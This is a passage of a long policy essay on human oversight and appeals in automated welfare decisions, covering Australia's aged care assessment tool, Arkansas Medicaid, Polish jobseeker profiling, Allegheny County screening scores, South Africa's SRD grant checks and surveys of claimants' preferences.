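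That figure is weak evidence about people who did not ask for a review. People are more likely to ask when something has clearly gone wrong, and a result may change because an answer on the form was wrong, not because the formula was at fault. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If they kept up that pace, fewer than 1 per cent of the people they assessed asked for a review. The rest may have been satisfied, or too ill or discouraged to object within the 28 days allowed.

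The strongest official criticism came from the Commonwealth Ombudsman on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One called for plain-language explanations, a route to review and published algorithms, and the other called for a body to audit automated decisions. The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. The department had published information about the classification algorithm three weeks earlier, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce someone's result.

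The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct, so its findings are about authority and explanation, and would hold true even if the algorithm is very accurate. Other critics go further than the evidence allows. The Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) states that the tool consistently underestimates people's needs. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected more than 150 examples of wrong results. These may all be genuine, but providers earn more when their clients have more funding, and collected complaints cannot show how common the errors are.

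Aged Care Insite argues that the IAT combines 11 clinical tests and that their errors compound. They might, but errors in different tests can also cancel out. The article's stronger point is that no studies show how well integrated assessments predict the services people use and what happens to them.

The department cites a 2023 trial with 22,000 assessments, and the 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to adjust the algorithm. But Liao reports evidence from a Senate hearing that nobody trialled the algorithm before the launch. Both accounts could be true, because the trial tested questions and collected data. Taylor Fry, the consultancy that reviewed the data, did not examine the model built from them, and said that judging whether the system needed a human decision-maker was outside its brief. It also advised that a classification system meant for funding should first run for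 a time without affecting anyone's money.

The department could learn more fairly cheaply by having experienced assessors choose a level for several thousand people before seeing the algorithm's result, and then having other experts examine the cases where the two results differ. This would show whether the algorithm's levels are usually lower than the assessors', and for whom, though it would not reveal a "true" level of need, because experts also disagree with each other.

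### The case for keeping assessors out of it

The government took away the override because it thought assessors had used their discretion unequally. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the inquiry that under the old system people with similar needs got very different amounts, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors approved 20 to 25 per cent of packages at the highest level, but in some places they approved as many as 60 per cent at that level. Pugh added that people had accumulated A$4 billion in unspent funds, which he took as a sign that some had received more than they needed.

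This is a serious argument about respect as well as money. If two widowers are equally frail and one gets twice as much because his assessor is generous, the other has been treated unfairly, even if his assessor was kind. Regional differences in health could explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people may have been unable to find a care worker to hire.

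Consistency also has drawbacks when the tool leaves out something important. If the form cannot record how exhausted the daughter is, the algorithm will leave out exhaustion in every case like hers. Agencies can also make discretion more equal without abolishing it, by requiring written reasons for each override, comparing how often different assessors override the tool, and having a second assessor look at unusual cases.

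The Senate passed a bill on 2 July 2026 to restore the override. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* explains that assessors could use it when they thought the tool had underestimated someone's needs or urgency. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and would let people assessed since 1 November 2025 ask for a backdated reassessment. The bill resembles the compromise in which a person must approve unfavourable decisions, since staff could raise a result but not lower it.

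If assessors used the bill's one-way override to raise 10,000 people by one level each, it would cost about A$96 million a year, because the average gap between levels is about A$9,600. If the total budget stayed the same, others would wait longer instead. A government with a fixed budget therefore has a reason to dislike an upward override even if every use of it is justified. That reason is unrelated to accuracy, and it would be more honest to lower the levels openly than to save the same amount through errors that staff are not allowed to correct.

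The bill lacks the government's support and has not become law. Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that a Senate committee's interim report in late November called for immediate legislation on the override. The committee also linked the tool's scoring to long delays and to people entering hospital or residential care too early. Yesil cautions that an override would not fix the scoring itself.

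### Exceptions instead of an override

The government prefers exceptions for particular groups. In June 2026 it created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool kept failing to capture how fast they were deteriorating. The June version of the user guide also added an indicator for progressive conditions. Opposition senator Anne Ruston saw the pathway as an admission that the algorithm does not work.

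By adding an exception to the rules, the department at least admits that the tool missed something assessors could see. The exception helps everyone in the affected group, including people whose assessors would not have noticed the problem. But it comes too late for those who suffered before the department found out, and someone with an equally aggressive but rarer disease has to wait for the next update.

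A broader route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027. The Ombudsman had recommended going further and giving the official who signs the decision the power to replace any result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department merely noted this recommendation and pointed to its escalation process for complex cases. It has also announced an independent review of the algorithm, due to report in the first half of 2027.

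How well this route works will depend largely on who decides that a case is exceptional. If the assessor can send the widower's case to someone with the power to change the level, and gets an answer within days, the route may do most of what an override would. If the widower has to prove that his case is unlike other people's, the route will miss ordinary errors, because having a tired daughter is not exceptional. An extra stage could also lengthen waits. ANAO reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days.

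Under the Australian disability law, which sets a test for automating evaluative decisions, cases that the written instructions do not cover go to an official. Under the aged care rules, the algorithm produces a result for every applicant, and staff who think a case should not have been covered must then argue for that.

### Nurses in Arkansas

Arkansas made a similar change in 2016 to its Medicaid programme for disabled people who need care at home. Until then, a nurse visited each person, assessed their needs and decided how many hours of care a week the state would pay for. Afterwards, nurses still visited and asked more than 200 questions, but an algorithm used some of the answers to sort people into categories, each with a fixed number of hours.

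In *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*, Lecher (2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, eat and use the toilet. Her care fell from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The nurse could not explain the cut or change it.

The case went to court, where the recipients' lawyers learned how much depended on a few answers. One assessor had recorded no foot problems for a man who had no foot. The software also mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy. In 2018 a judge stopped the state from using the system because the state had not given the public proper notice before adopting it, so the ruling did not establish a right to a nurse's judgement.

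Any nurse could have seen that an amputee had a problem with his foot, and under the old system she could have allowed for it when setting his hours of care. Arkansas changed the system because different nurses gave different hours to similar people. But the change also stopped nurses from correcting obvious mistakes, and the state could have made their decisions more consistent without taking away that power.

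### "Real people" and disability plans

Australia's disability agency plans to base participants' budgets on I-CAN, a structured interview that rates how often someone needs support in different parts of life and how intensive it must be. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes a move towards computer-guided tools that generate budgets after these assessments, and reports fears of "robo-planning". Guardian Australia reported in December 2025 that staff would have no discretion to amend the computed plans.

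The agency replies that real people will approve every plan, but real people also approve every aged care classification. The reply would be reassuring if the person approving a plan could look at the interview, decide that the budget is too low and raise it. If she can only confirm that the interviewer completed the form, a participant has little reason to care that a person is involved. The agency could resolve this by saying what an official may do when she disagrees with a budget.

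### Poland's rarely used override

Giving a person the formal power to override a decision is not enough either. In 2014 Poland began profiling unemployed people. A clerk asked each jobseeker a set of questions, and a computer used the answers and the registration record to place them in one of three profiles, based on how far they seemed from finding work and how ready they were to look for it. The profile determined what kinds of help they could get. People in the third profile, considered the hardest to place in work, could get very little.

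Clerks were allowed to change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, found in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that they did so in 0.58 per cent of cases. Clerks said that they had too little time to consider each case and worried about what their superiors would think if they made a change, and some believed that the computer was objective.

Many clerks in Poland thought the profiling was of little use, so their low override rate seems unlikely to mean that the software was nearly always right. The government abolished the system after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis in 2018.

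The incentives help to explain the number. Clerks had to take responsibility for changing the computer's profile but did not have to explain accepting it, even if the jobseeker lost all chance of a training course. An agency could change this by asking clerks to write a sentence of justification when they confirm an adverse result as well as when they depart from one. That would take longer, and some clerks would probably paste the same sentence every time.

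### Screeners who noticed bad scores

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which to investigate. Since 2016 the county has shown them a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor agrees not to open one.

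For a time, a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out the correct scores and compared families for whom staff had seen the same score, some correctly and some in error. If staff had simply obeyed the score, both groups would have been investigated at the same rate. Instead, staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it.

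They could do this because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so a score of 19 for a family with no worrying history looked odd. The Dutch officials who received a high risk score with no reasons had no comparable way to tell whether it was wrong, and were under pressure to treat parents as suspects.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied the same county and estimated that relying on the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated. The gap in the decisions staff actually made was 9 per cent. This shows that staff changed the results considerably and in a consistent direction, but it does not prove that their decisions were better, since the researchers could not know which children were truly at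 risk.

This evidence comes from one county, where staff were handling reports about children's safety. People tend to take such reports seriously even when they are busy, while an official on her ninetieth benefits claim of the day may be less alert. The wrong scores were also not assigned at random. Still, the staff did well when the fault occurred, and it was closer to a fair test of human oversight than most agencies ever run.

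### Do officials defer to computers?

The usual explanation for poor oversight is automation bias, which Citron feared would affect hearing officers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction of the teachers' performance. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others were told that an identical prediction came from a human expert.

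Comparing the algorithm with an expert matters because people who follow a computer's advice might follow anyone's. In all three experiments, with 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants, participants did not follow the algorithm more than they followed the expert.

In the second experiment, however, participants were more likely to accept a negative prediction when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, regardless of who or what made the prediction. If officials behave this way, they will correct the software's mistakes about some claimants and accept similar mistakes about others. That could make an office less fair than if its officials could not override the software, or if it used no software.

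The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the recent childcare benefits affair had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, officials can learn to be more careful, but it may take a national scandal, and the effect could fade.

A larger and more recent experiment was less encouraging. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice that discriminated against certain applicants, and others received advice designed to be fair. The professionals followed both kinds about equally often, so their oversight did little to prevent discrimination, even though they were free to ignore the advice.

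None of these participants was handling a real claim, so the experiments probably understate how carefully a conscientious official will check when someone's rent is at stake. They may also understate how tired she will be after months of approving results that are nearly always right. If a tool is wrong once in 200 cases, an official who handles 20 cases a day will see about one error every two weeks, and it is hard to stay vigilant for something so rare. As systems become more accurate, officials may therefore become less likely to catch each remaining error.

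### Choosing whom an official investigates

Software can also shape decisions by determining whose case an official sees. In 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has been testing a model that selects benefit claims for review. An official then examines each one, so the model does not stop anyone's payments by itself.

An earlier department model shows why this is only a partial safeguard. It flagged possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, and the department's own analysis found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department stressed that a person always made the final decision. But that person could clear an honest claimant only after an investigation, during which the claimant might have to find old bank statements and wait for money. No official reviewed the requests of dishonest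 claimants whom the model missed.

Officials may also look harder at a claim when they know a model selected it. If reviewers find mistakes in 30 per cent of the selected claims, they may have found some of them because they expected to. A good trial would mix in claims chosen at random and not tell reviewers which are which. If they found mistakes in 20 per cent of the random claims, the model would be less impressive than it seemed. Comparing the two groups would also show how much scrutiny honest people in each group face.

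### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, doubts that people can oversee algorithms as legislators expect. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world that call for such oversight. He argues that people generally cannot perform this task because they defer to algorithms in some cases, wrongly override them in others, and are poor at judging when to trust them.

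Green thinks this makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective. A minister who wants to buy a doubtful system can say that an official will always make the final decision. This reassures the public, and if the system later harms people, the minister can blame the official. Without the promise of oversight, parliament might have refused to allow the system.

He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for a given decision, and then show with evidence that its planned oversight works. The public should be able to examine both the justification and the evidence before the system is used. Without evidence that officials will catch the errors, the agency could not rely on those officials as a safeguard.

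People who want a human to decide can reply that many of these failures are due to bad working conditions, and that governments have rarely tried human decisions properly. Polish clerks lacked time and feared their managers, Dutch officials received no reasons, and Australian aged care assessors lack authority. Allegheny's screeners had authority and independent evidence, and they noticed wrong scores without being told.

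This reply shows that Green's pessimism about people is too general, but it does not weaken his proposal much. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could ignore the AI and still followed discriminatory advice, so the authority to overrule the AI is not enough by itself. An agency can't tell from a job description whether a particular arrangement will work like Allegheny's or like Poland's, so it has to test the arrangement, as Green recommends.

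Proper conditions for review also cost money. If officials need 20 minutes and a conversation with the claimant to spot an error, a government that installed the software to save staff time may lose most of the saving. Green worries that the government will promise such oversight and then fund only 30 seconds per case. That has happened often enough that a legislator should ask for the staffing figures before voting.

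### Measuring whether involvement is meaningful

European data protection authorities say that human oversight counts only if the person doing it has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Courts have also begun to examine what human reviewers actually do. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's claim that staff had reviewed its decisions to cut off several drivers, and found that the human role was little more than symbolic. The same year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily when deciding whether to offer a contract.

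A benefits agency could check its officials with a few figures. The override rate, the share of the system's results that officials change, is the easiest to collect. A rate near zero is suspicious if other evidence suggests that the system makes mistakes, but a higher rate is not always better.

Suppose a program proposes 100 refusals and 8 of them are wrong. In one office, officials overturn 5 refusals, 4 of them wrong ones. This fixes 4 mistakes and adds 1, leaving 5 wrong decisions. In another office, officials also overturn 5 refusals but choose them no better than chance. On average they fix 0.4 mistakes and add 4.6, leaving 12.2 wrong decisions. Both offices have an override rate of 5 per cent, so that rate alone does not show whether officials reduce the number of wrong decisions.

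The agency also needs to know whether officials' changes are right. It could have experts re-examine a random sample of overridden and confirmed decisions. It could also plant test cases with known errors among the real ones and count how many the officials catch, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into luggage scans. Because the cases are invented, no claimant suffers if an official misses one.

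Time is easier to measure. If ten officials work 35 hours a week and confirm 7,000 results between them, they have

(10 × 35 × 60) / 7,000 = 3 minutes

for each, before breaks and meetings. Three minutes may be enough to check a bank balance. It is not enough to read a medical file, call the claimant and decide whether she had good reason to leave her job. Nevada's plan for five-minute rulings on unemployment benefits deserves this kind of scrutiny.

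The agency should also consider what information officials have that the software lacks. An official who sees only the score and the data behind it can check the arithmetic but has little basis for disagreeing. In Australia's jobseeker system, officials often corrected private companies' reports simply by asking the jobseeker what had happened. Talking to the recipient before a decision takes effect may correct more mistakes than requiring a second signature.

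Agencies that forbid staff to override an algorithm can still record when staff disagree with it. When senators asked how many times Australia's aged care officials had challenged the algorithm's result, the department could not say. It had set out to monitor unauthorised overrides, but it would have learned far more about whether the tool works by asking assessors, at the end of each assessment, which level they would have chosen.

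## Can an appeal be fair if no person hears it?

If an official can correct a decision after it takes effect, it matters less that no official could correct it beforehand. Many people who would let a program make the first decision therefore insist that a person hear the appeal. Shany would accept that arrangement, and Britain's 2025 data law offers something similar. But in South Africa, where one benefit has had millions of automated refusals and a tribunal of people considers the appeals, almost no appeals succeed.

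### What a challenge needs

A contestable decision rests on facts or judgement that someone could dispute, and the person affected has a real chance of changing it. For that she needs:

1. notice of the decision, in time to object;
2. reasons that refer to her own case;
3. access to the data the agency used;
4. a chance to add evidence;
5. money to live on while she waits;
6. a reviewer who can replace the result with a new one.

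A clear explanation, a chance to submit evidence and a reviewer who can change the decision depend on each other. If the agency tells the woman from the warehouse only that her income was too high, she may not realise that it counted her last wage in the wrong month. If she finds out but isn't allowed to send in her payslip, knowing about the mistake doesn't help her. If a reviewer accepts the payslip but can only ask the agency to look again, the decision may stay the same.

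An agency could provide the first five with or without staff, so whether an appeal needs a person depends mainly on whether the reviewer must be one.

### A grant that computers check every month

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 to help unemployed adults during the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to roughly 8 million people, and the government has extended it until March 2028 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). Applicants must be between 18 and 59 and have no more than R624 a month from other sources.

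May (2026), in *Digital Profiteers (Part One)*, reports that the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) first compares applicants' details with government records of salaries, unemployment insurance, student aid and tax. Brenton van Vrede, who manages grant operations at SASSA, said the tax records could be 18 months out of date and the checks had wrongly excluded a lot of people.

SASSA therefore added a check of bank accounts. Each month it sends the banks a file of names. A program adds up the money that entered each account the month before, and the banks report whose total exceeded R624. Van Vrede thought errors were unlikely because the program only has to add. The addition is probably reliable, but the total includes loans, gifts and money that belongs to somebody else. *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues, 2025)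 reports a survey of poor adults who had missed the grant in at least one of three months. One respondent's mother sewed clothes for church members, who sometimes paid her through the respondent's account.

According to May, SASSA first tried the bank check on appeal, to reassess people whom government records had ruled out, and then made it part of the first decision. That may have improved first decisions, but it left the appeal with only the sources of information that SASSA had already used.

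### One deposit, examined twice

Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother in KwaZulu-Natal, began receiving the grant in 2021. In January 2023 SASSA told her that the bank check had found additional income. In testimony that May quotes, she told the High Court that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial.

If she had appealed, she would have had 90 days to do it on a website, and she could not have submitted any evidence or information missing from her application. Howson and colleagues report that an appeal only reran the same automated checks. Her account would still have shown R1,000 for that month, which is more than R624, so she would have lost. Further appeals would have had the same result, because the arithmetic was correct.

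If a person who could look at documents had reviewed Sibya's case, she could have sent the death certificate and the undertaker's bill, and her earlier bank statements would have shown no similar payments. The reviewer might have needed 20 minutes to see that the payment was a single gift for a funeral and restore the grant.

In the second version, Sibya was helped by the right to add evidence rather than by having a person decide her appeal. South Africa's rules already provide for people to decide these appeals. The minister appoints them to an Independent Tribunal, and The Citizen, a South African newspaper, describes them as independent professionals from outside the agency and the department. It is unclear from the regulations how this fits with an appeal that only repeats automated checks. Perhaps the members approve the results of the checks. Even a conscientious member who could see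 only Sibya's application and the bank's answer would have had little choice but to refuse her.

A program could have used that evidence too. If the appeal form had included a question about what the R1,000 was for, and the program had checked six months of deposits instead of one month, it could have detected that the money arrived only once. A fixed rule that ignored one-off payments would then have given her the right result within seconds, while a tribunal might take three months.

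It is harder to write a rule for a man whose sister sends him R700 every month for their mother's medicine. If he has no receipts, the decision depends on whether the reviewer believes him. In *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026) argue that without human review the system misses the context of informal livelihoods like his. A person who can ask him questions has an advantage, which is partly why the court in *Goldberg v. Kelly* wanted recipients to be able to speak to the decision-maker. But officials are not especially good at telling who is honest, and a suspicious one could treat him worse than a program with a generous rule would.

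### What the High Court decided

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court over the grant's rules. In January 2025, Judge Twala of the High Court ruled for them on nearly every point in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). He held that people must be able to apply at an office as well as online. He defined income as money received regularly from work, business or investments, and financial support as regular money that the recipient has a legal right to receive. Under these definitions, Sibya's R1,000 is neither income nor financial support. He also declared the rules behind the database and bank checks unconstitutional.

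The judge deleted the "not" from a regulation that said people "may not" submit new evidence on appeal. The government had already conceded that the appeal was too narrow and should become a complete rehearing. A regulation in Acts Online's *Social Assistance Act, 2004 (Act No. 13 of 2004)* confirms that this grant has its own appeal procedure, separate from the ordinary rules for social assistance appeals.

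The National Treasury also used the concession to defend the automated checks, arguing that a broader appeal would deal with anyone they had wrongly excluded. This is more or less the view of people who think that a good appeal makes an automated first decision acceptable. Twala answered, when discussing the online application, that the delay before an appeal would be too long for the applicant. Someone with almost no income cannot easily wait 90 days, however good the tribunal is. An appeal is therefore a poor substitute for a first decision based on the right questions, unless the agency pays people while they wait.

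The judgment does not establish a right to a human decision. When Twala found the bank check unfair, he mentioned that it was "fully automated", but his reasons concerned what it counted as income and whom it left out. He also objected to letting officials decide what to do when the databases and the banks disagreed, because this gave them "unfettered discretion". The legal scholar Mark Gaffley concludes from the judgment, in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but that somebody has to monitor them.

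The budget makes the case harder to interpret. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had too little to live on but budgeted for about 10.5 million, and Twala concluded that it had used the checks to limit the number of recipients. A government that wants fewer recipients has little reason to build an appeal that works, whether or not a person hears it. Jason Brickhill, who represents the two organisations, has argued that a government with a limited budget should openly change who qualifies.

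### The government's appeal

The government appealed, which suspended the ruling. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026, and Damons reported on 25 November that the judges had not yet ruled. SASSA's contracts with six banks run until July 2027 and also cover other grants, including those for children, disabled people and pensioners. Recipients of those grants face a means test every six months.

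According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the lawyer for SASSA told the court that about 15 million people were on the grant's system and that requiring human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". He accepted that outdated records could wrongly exclude people but said they could appeal to have the information corrected. This answer is good only if people can correct the information on appeal, and the regulation before the High Court did not let them add anything new.

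The warning about paralysis is much more convincing for first decisions than for appeals. If officials spent 20 minutes a month on each of 15 million people, SASSA would need about 33,000 of them, assuming each works 150 hours a month on the task. There were 516,442 appeals about the grant for June 2022, according to a parliamentary reply on the People's Assembly website. At 20 minutes each, those would require about 1,150 officials. The nearly 1.3 million appeals for May 2022 would have required about 2,900.

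Those are still large numbers for a grant of R370, and 20 minutes of an official's time might cost a large part of one month's payment. But SASSA could avoid many of the appeals by asking people about unusual deposits before refusing the grant. It could also have a program reconsider each case with the new information, and pass a case to an official only if the program still refuses it. However, this extra stage adds another point at which people may give up.

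### Millions of appeals and few successes

In 2024 the Department of Social Development reported that about 2 per cent of roughly 10 million appeals had succeeded. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the organisations challenging the rules put the rejection rate at 99 per cent at the hearing in August 2026. They also said that the databases wrongly excluded people 33 per cent of the time, and called these figures a "massive red flag".

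A low success rate for appeals can mean that the first decisions were nearly all correct or that the appeal process cannot detect mistakes. John Mokoele, the department's director of appeals, favoured the first explanation, saying that better data validation caught people who did not qualify. He added that most people now realised that "even appealing may not yield positive results".

The survey by Howson and colleagues points towards the second explanation. SASSA gave another source of income as the reason for 71 per cent of the rejections in the survey, but the researchers judged that only about 24 per cent of those rejected had too much money to qualify. The researchers work for the think tank that brought the case, and they relied on what people told them about their own income. They also surveyed only people who had missed the grant, so their figures do not show how often SASSA is wrong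 about applicants in general. Still, respondents would have had to hide a great deal of income to account for such a large difference.

The usual objection to relying on appeals is that hardly anyone appeals. In Australia's aged care system, few people requested a review, but a high share of the requests that the department decided on the merits succeeded. In South Africa, by contrast, among survey respondents who had applied for the grant, 84 per cent had appealed at least once and only 5.3 per cent had ever won.

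Both systems can leave most mistakes in place, because

share of wrongful refusals corrected = share of wrongly refused people who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 100 people. If 84 of them appeal and 5 per cent of the appeals succeed, about 4 people get their money. If only 5 appeal and 60 per cent succeed, 3 people get it. Simplifying the appeal form would barely help in the first system, where most people already appeal, and so few appeal in the second that a better tribunal would barely help there either. If 60 people appealed and 80 per cent of them succeeded, the agency would correct 48 of its 100 mistakes, far more than in either system but still fewer than half.

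Howson and colleagues found that some groups in South Africa were less likely to appeal: men, people with little or no internet access, people who had applied on someone else's phone, and those without a university or college education. Their sample was younger and better educated than actual applicants, so it probably understates the problem. During the hearing in August, one judge asked why people "without the means to even buy a cellphone" could not get help at SASSA's offices. The same question applies to appeals, which people also have to lodge online.

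### A tribunal that can only order a new assessment

Reviewers also need the power to replace a bad result. Guardian Australia reported in December 2025 that, under Australia's plans for disability budgets, the tribunal would be able to order a new assessment of a participant's needs but not change the participant's plan. The 2026 disability law gives people the same rights of review whether a program or an official made the decision, but those rights are a weak protection if the tribunal cannot change the plan in either case.

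Suppose a woman with multiple sclerosis receives a budget of A$40,000, and a tribunal member who hears from her and her doctor is convinced that she needs A$60,000. If the interviewer who used I-CAN, the agency's assessment tool, misunderstood how often she falls, a new interview may solve the problem. But if the interviewer recorded everything correctly and the formula gives too little weight to falls, a second interview will produce the same answers and roughly the same budget, so she could win every appeal and still not receive the extra money.

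The main argument for limiting the tribunal is consistency, which was also the argument for limiting aged care assessors. Participants with good lawyers might also get more than those without. If the tribunal gave written reasons for each change, it would reduce that risk and help the agency see which needs its formula misses.

The woman would get a much fuller hearing than Sibya could have had, because she could bring evidence and speak to a person who might believe her. Yet under both procedures, the applicant goes back to the calculation she is complaining about. Those who think the state owes people recognition may prefer the Australian procedure, since somebody has at least considered her case. But it would be strange to call it respectful to listen to someone, agree with her and leave her with the wrong budget.

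### A referee with five minutes

In Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, the claimant still has a hearing and can present evidence before generative AI recommends a ruling. The state hoped a human referee would then need only five minutes to check the recommendation.

People speak at about 150 words a minute, so a one-hour hearing produces a transcript of around 9,000 words. A referee who reads 250 words a minute would need 36 minutes to read it, without looking at any other evidence. If he has five minutes, he must rely on his memory of the hearing or on the AI's account of it. If he conducted the hearing, he might notice that the draft leaves out the claimant's main point. Otherwise he could check little more than whether the draft makes sense, and a draft can make sense and still be mistaken.

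More is at stake in an appeal than in a first decision, because the referee may be the last person who can correct a mistake about what happened. Unemployment appeals also depend on questions such as whether someone had good reason to leave her job, and the case for human judgement is strongest for questions of this kind.

Nevada's plan could still help claimants by speeding up rulings, since someone who waits months for one may lose her home before she wins. A referee who no longer has to type up the evidence could also spend that time thinking about it. The state could protect the referee's judgement by having him write down his conclusion before he sees the AI's draft. If the AI then proved more accurate than referees on their own, Huq would have a good reason to prefer it. Susienka would reply that a referee who approves a draft in five minutes has not made the judgement himself, even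 if he listened carefully at the hearing.

### Helping people who do not appeal

The same technology could help claimants appeal. A language model could explain a refusal in plain words, prompt them to say what a deposit was for, suggest which documents would prove it and draft the appeal. This would be useful in South Africa, where people could apply for the grant only in English when Howson and colleagues did their survey. Few people who live on less than R624 a month can pay a lawyer for this help.

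Such help would do little for someone without a phone, and people with poor internet access are already among the least likely to appeal. Staff or volunteers at a library or benefits office could use the software for them. The Pennsylvania food stamp experiment suggests that a helper can make a large difference, even with no power over the decision.

The advice could also be wrong. If a model turns "my uncle gave me something for the funeral" into a confident statement about a loan, the agency may accuse the claimant of lying. And if millions of people can produce a well-argued appeal in two minutes, the agency may decide that only another program can read them all. This might not be so bad if both programs worked from accurate facts and a person settled any remaining disputes. But help with writing would not have saved Sibya's appeal, because the rules did not let her add an explanation.

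When one person's case exposes a fault, the agency can look for everyone else it may have affected without waiting for them to appeal. If a tribunal decided that SASSA should not have counted the burial money, SASSA could ask the banks to identify everyone whose total exceeded R624 because of a single unusual deposit, then contact those people and ask what the money was for.

The agency could also have officials re-examine a random sample of refusals, including ones that nobody challenged. If they found that 200 of 1,000 refusals were wrong, but that only 10 of those 200 people had appealed and won, the agency would know that its appeals were missing 95 per cent of its mistakes. It could not learn this from the appeals alone.

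## What recipients say about being judged by a machine or a person

An audit can show how many refusals are wrong, but researchers have to ask people whether they mind getting a correct refusal from a program. Most researchers have asked the general public to imagine a decision about someone else, often in court. A few have asked people who claim benefits, and their answers differ somewhat.

### Speed, mistakes and who decides

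The most useful evidence comes from *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025), which reports three studies with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. The first study used a representative sample of 987 Americans, a fifth of whom received welfare. Participants imagined a claim that a public servant would decide in eight weeks. An AI program would decide it one to six weeks sooner but make 5 to 30 per cent more false rejections. Participants rated their preference for each of the 36 combinations of speed and error, from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

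Among those who answered for themselves, making the AI a week faster offset the drop in its rating from about 2.4 percentage points more false rejections. In the second study, with 1,462 people in Britain and a four-week wait, a week offset 5 points. These figures do not mean that people would accept the AI on such terms. They also depend on how participants understood "more false rejections". Suppose officials wrongly reject 10 of every 100 entitled people. An AI that makes 5 per cent more false rejections could reject 15 of them, if participants read this as percentage points, or 10.5, if they read it as 5 per cent of the officials' 10. Participants who read it the second way were tolerating far fewer extra false rejections.

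The British study also came close to testing the case of two identical refusals, by including a combination in which the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as the public servant. The average answer was 45.4, slightly on the public servant's side of the midpoint. People therefore seem to prefer a person slightly even when performance is equal, though individual answers varied widely. Some participants may have doubted that the AI would be as accurate as described. The question was also about preference, and someone can prefer an official without thinking that a program would wrong her.

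Claimants were less willing than other people to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on a 100-point scale in the American study and 5.7 in the British one, where nearly half the participants received Universal Credit. These differences are small, and the studies do not explain them. Claimants may know more about the mistakes agencies make, trust the government less, or want a person to hear them.

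In the third study, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs, with no human option. Claimants cared almost as much as other participants about false rejections. They also preferred faster programs but gave speed only about half as much weight as the others did, although governments often defend automation by saying that people without an income cannot wait.

British claimants gave similar answers when asked directly about Universal Credit. *Administrative Fairness in the Digital Welfare State* reports a survey of 2,093 current and former claimants, who preferred accurate decisions to fast ones and, even more clearly, discretion to consistency. Australian officials removed aged care assessors' discretion to make decisions more consistent, but these claimants would apparently have kept it. However, people who choose discretion probably imagine an official using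 it in their favour.

Dong and colleagues also told some of their British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant. Participants believed this, but it had no detectable effect on their willingness to let the AI decide. This finding is awkward for Shany and others who think a human appeal makes an automated first decision acceptable. Participants may have expected appeals to fail or take too long, as they often do, or they may have objected to the first decision itself.

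### Guessing what claimants want

Other claimants and non-claimants in these studies had to answer as they thought the other group would. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to let the AI decide by 6.4 points in the American study and 4.2 points in the British one, even though Dong and colleagues paid the British participants three pence for every guess within five points of the truth. British claimants predicted non-claimants' answers much better, with an average error of less than one point. The difference between the groups was less clear in the American study, where claimants also guessed badly.

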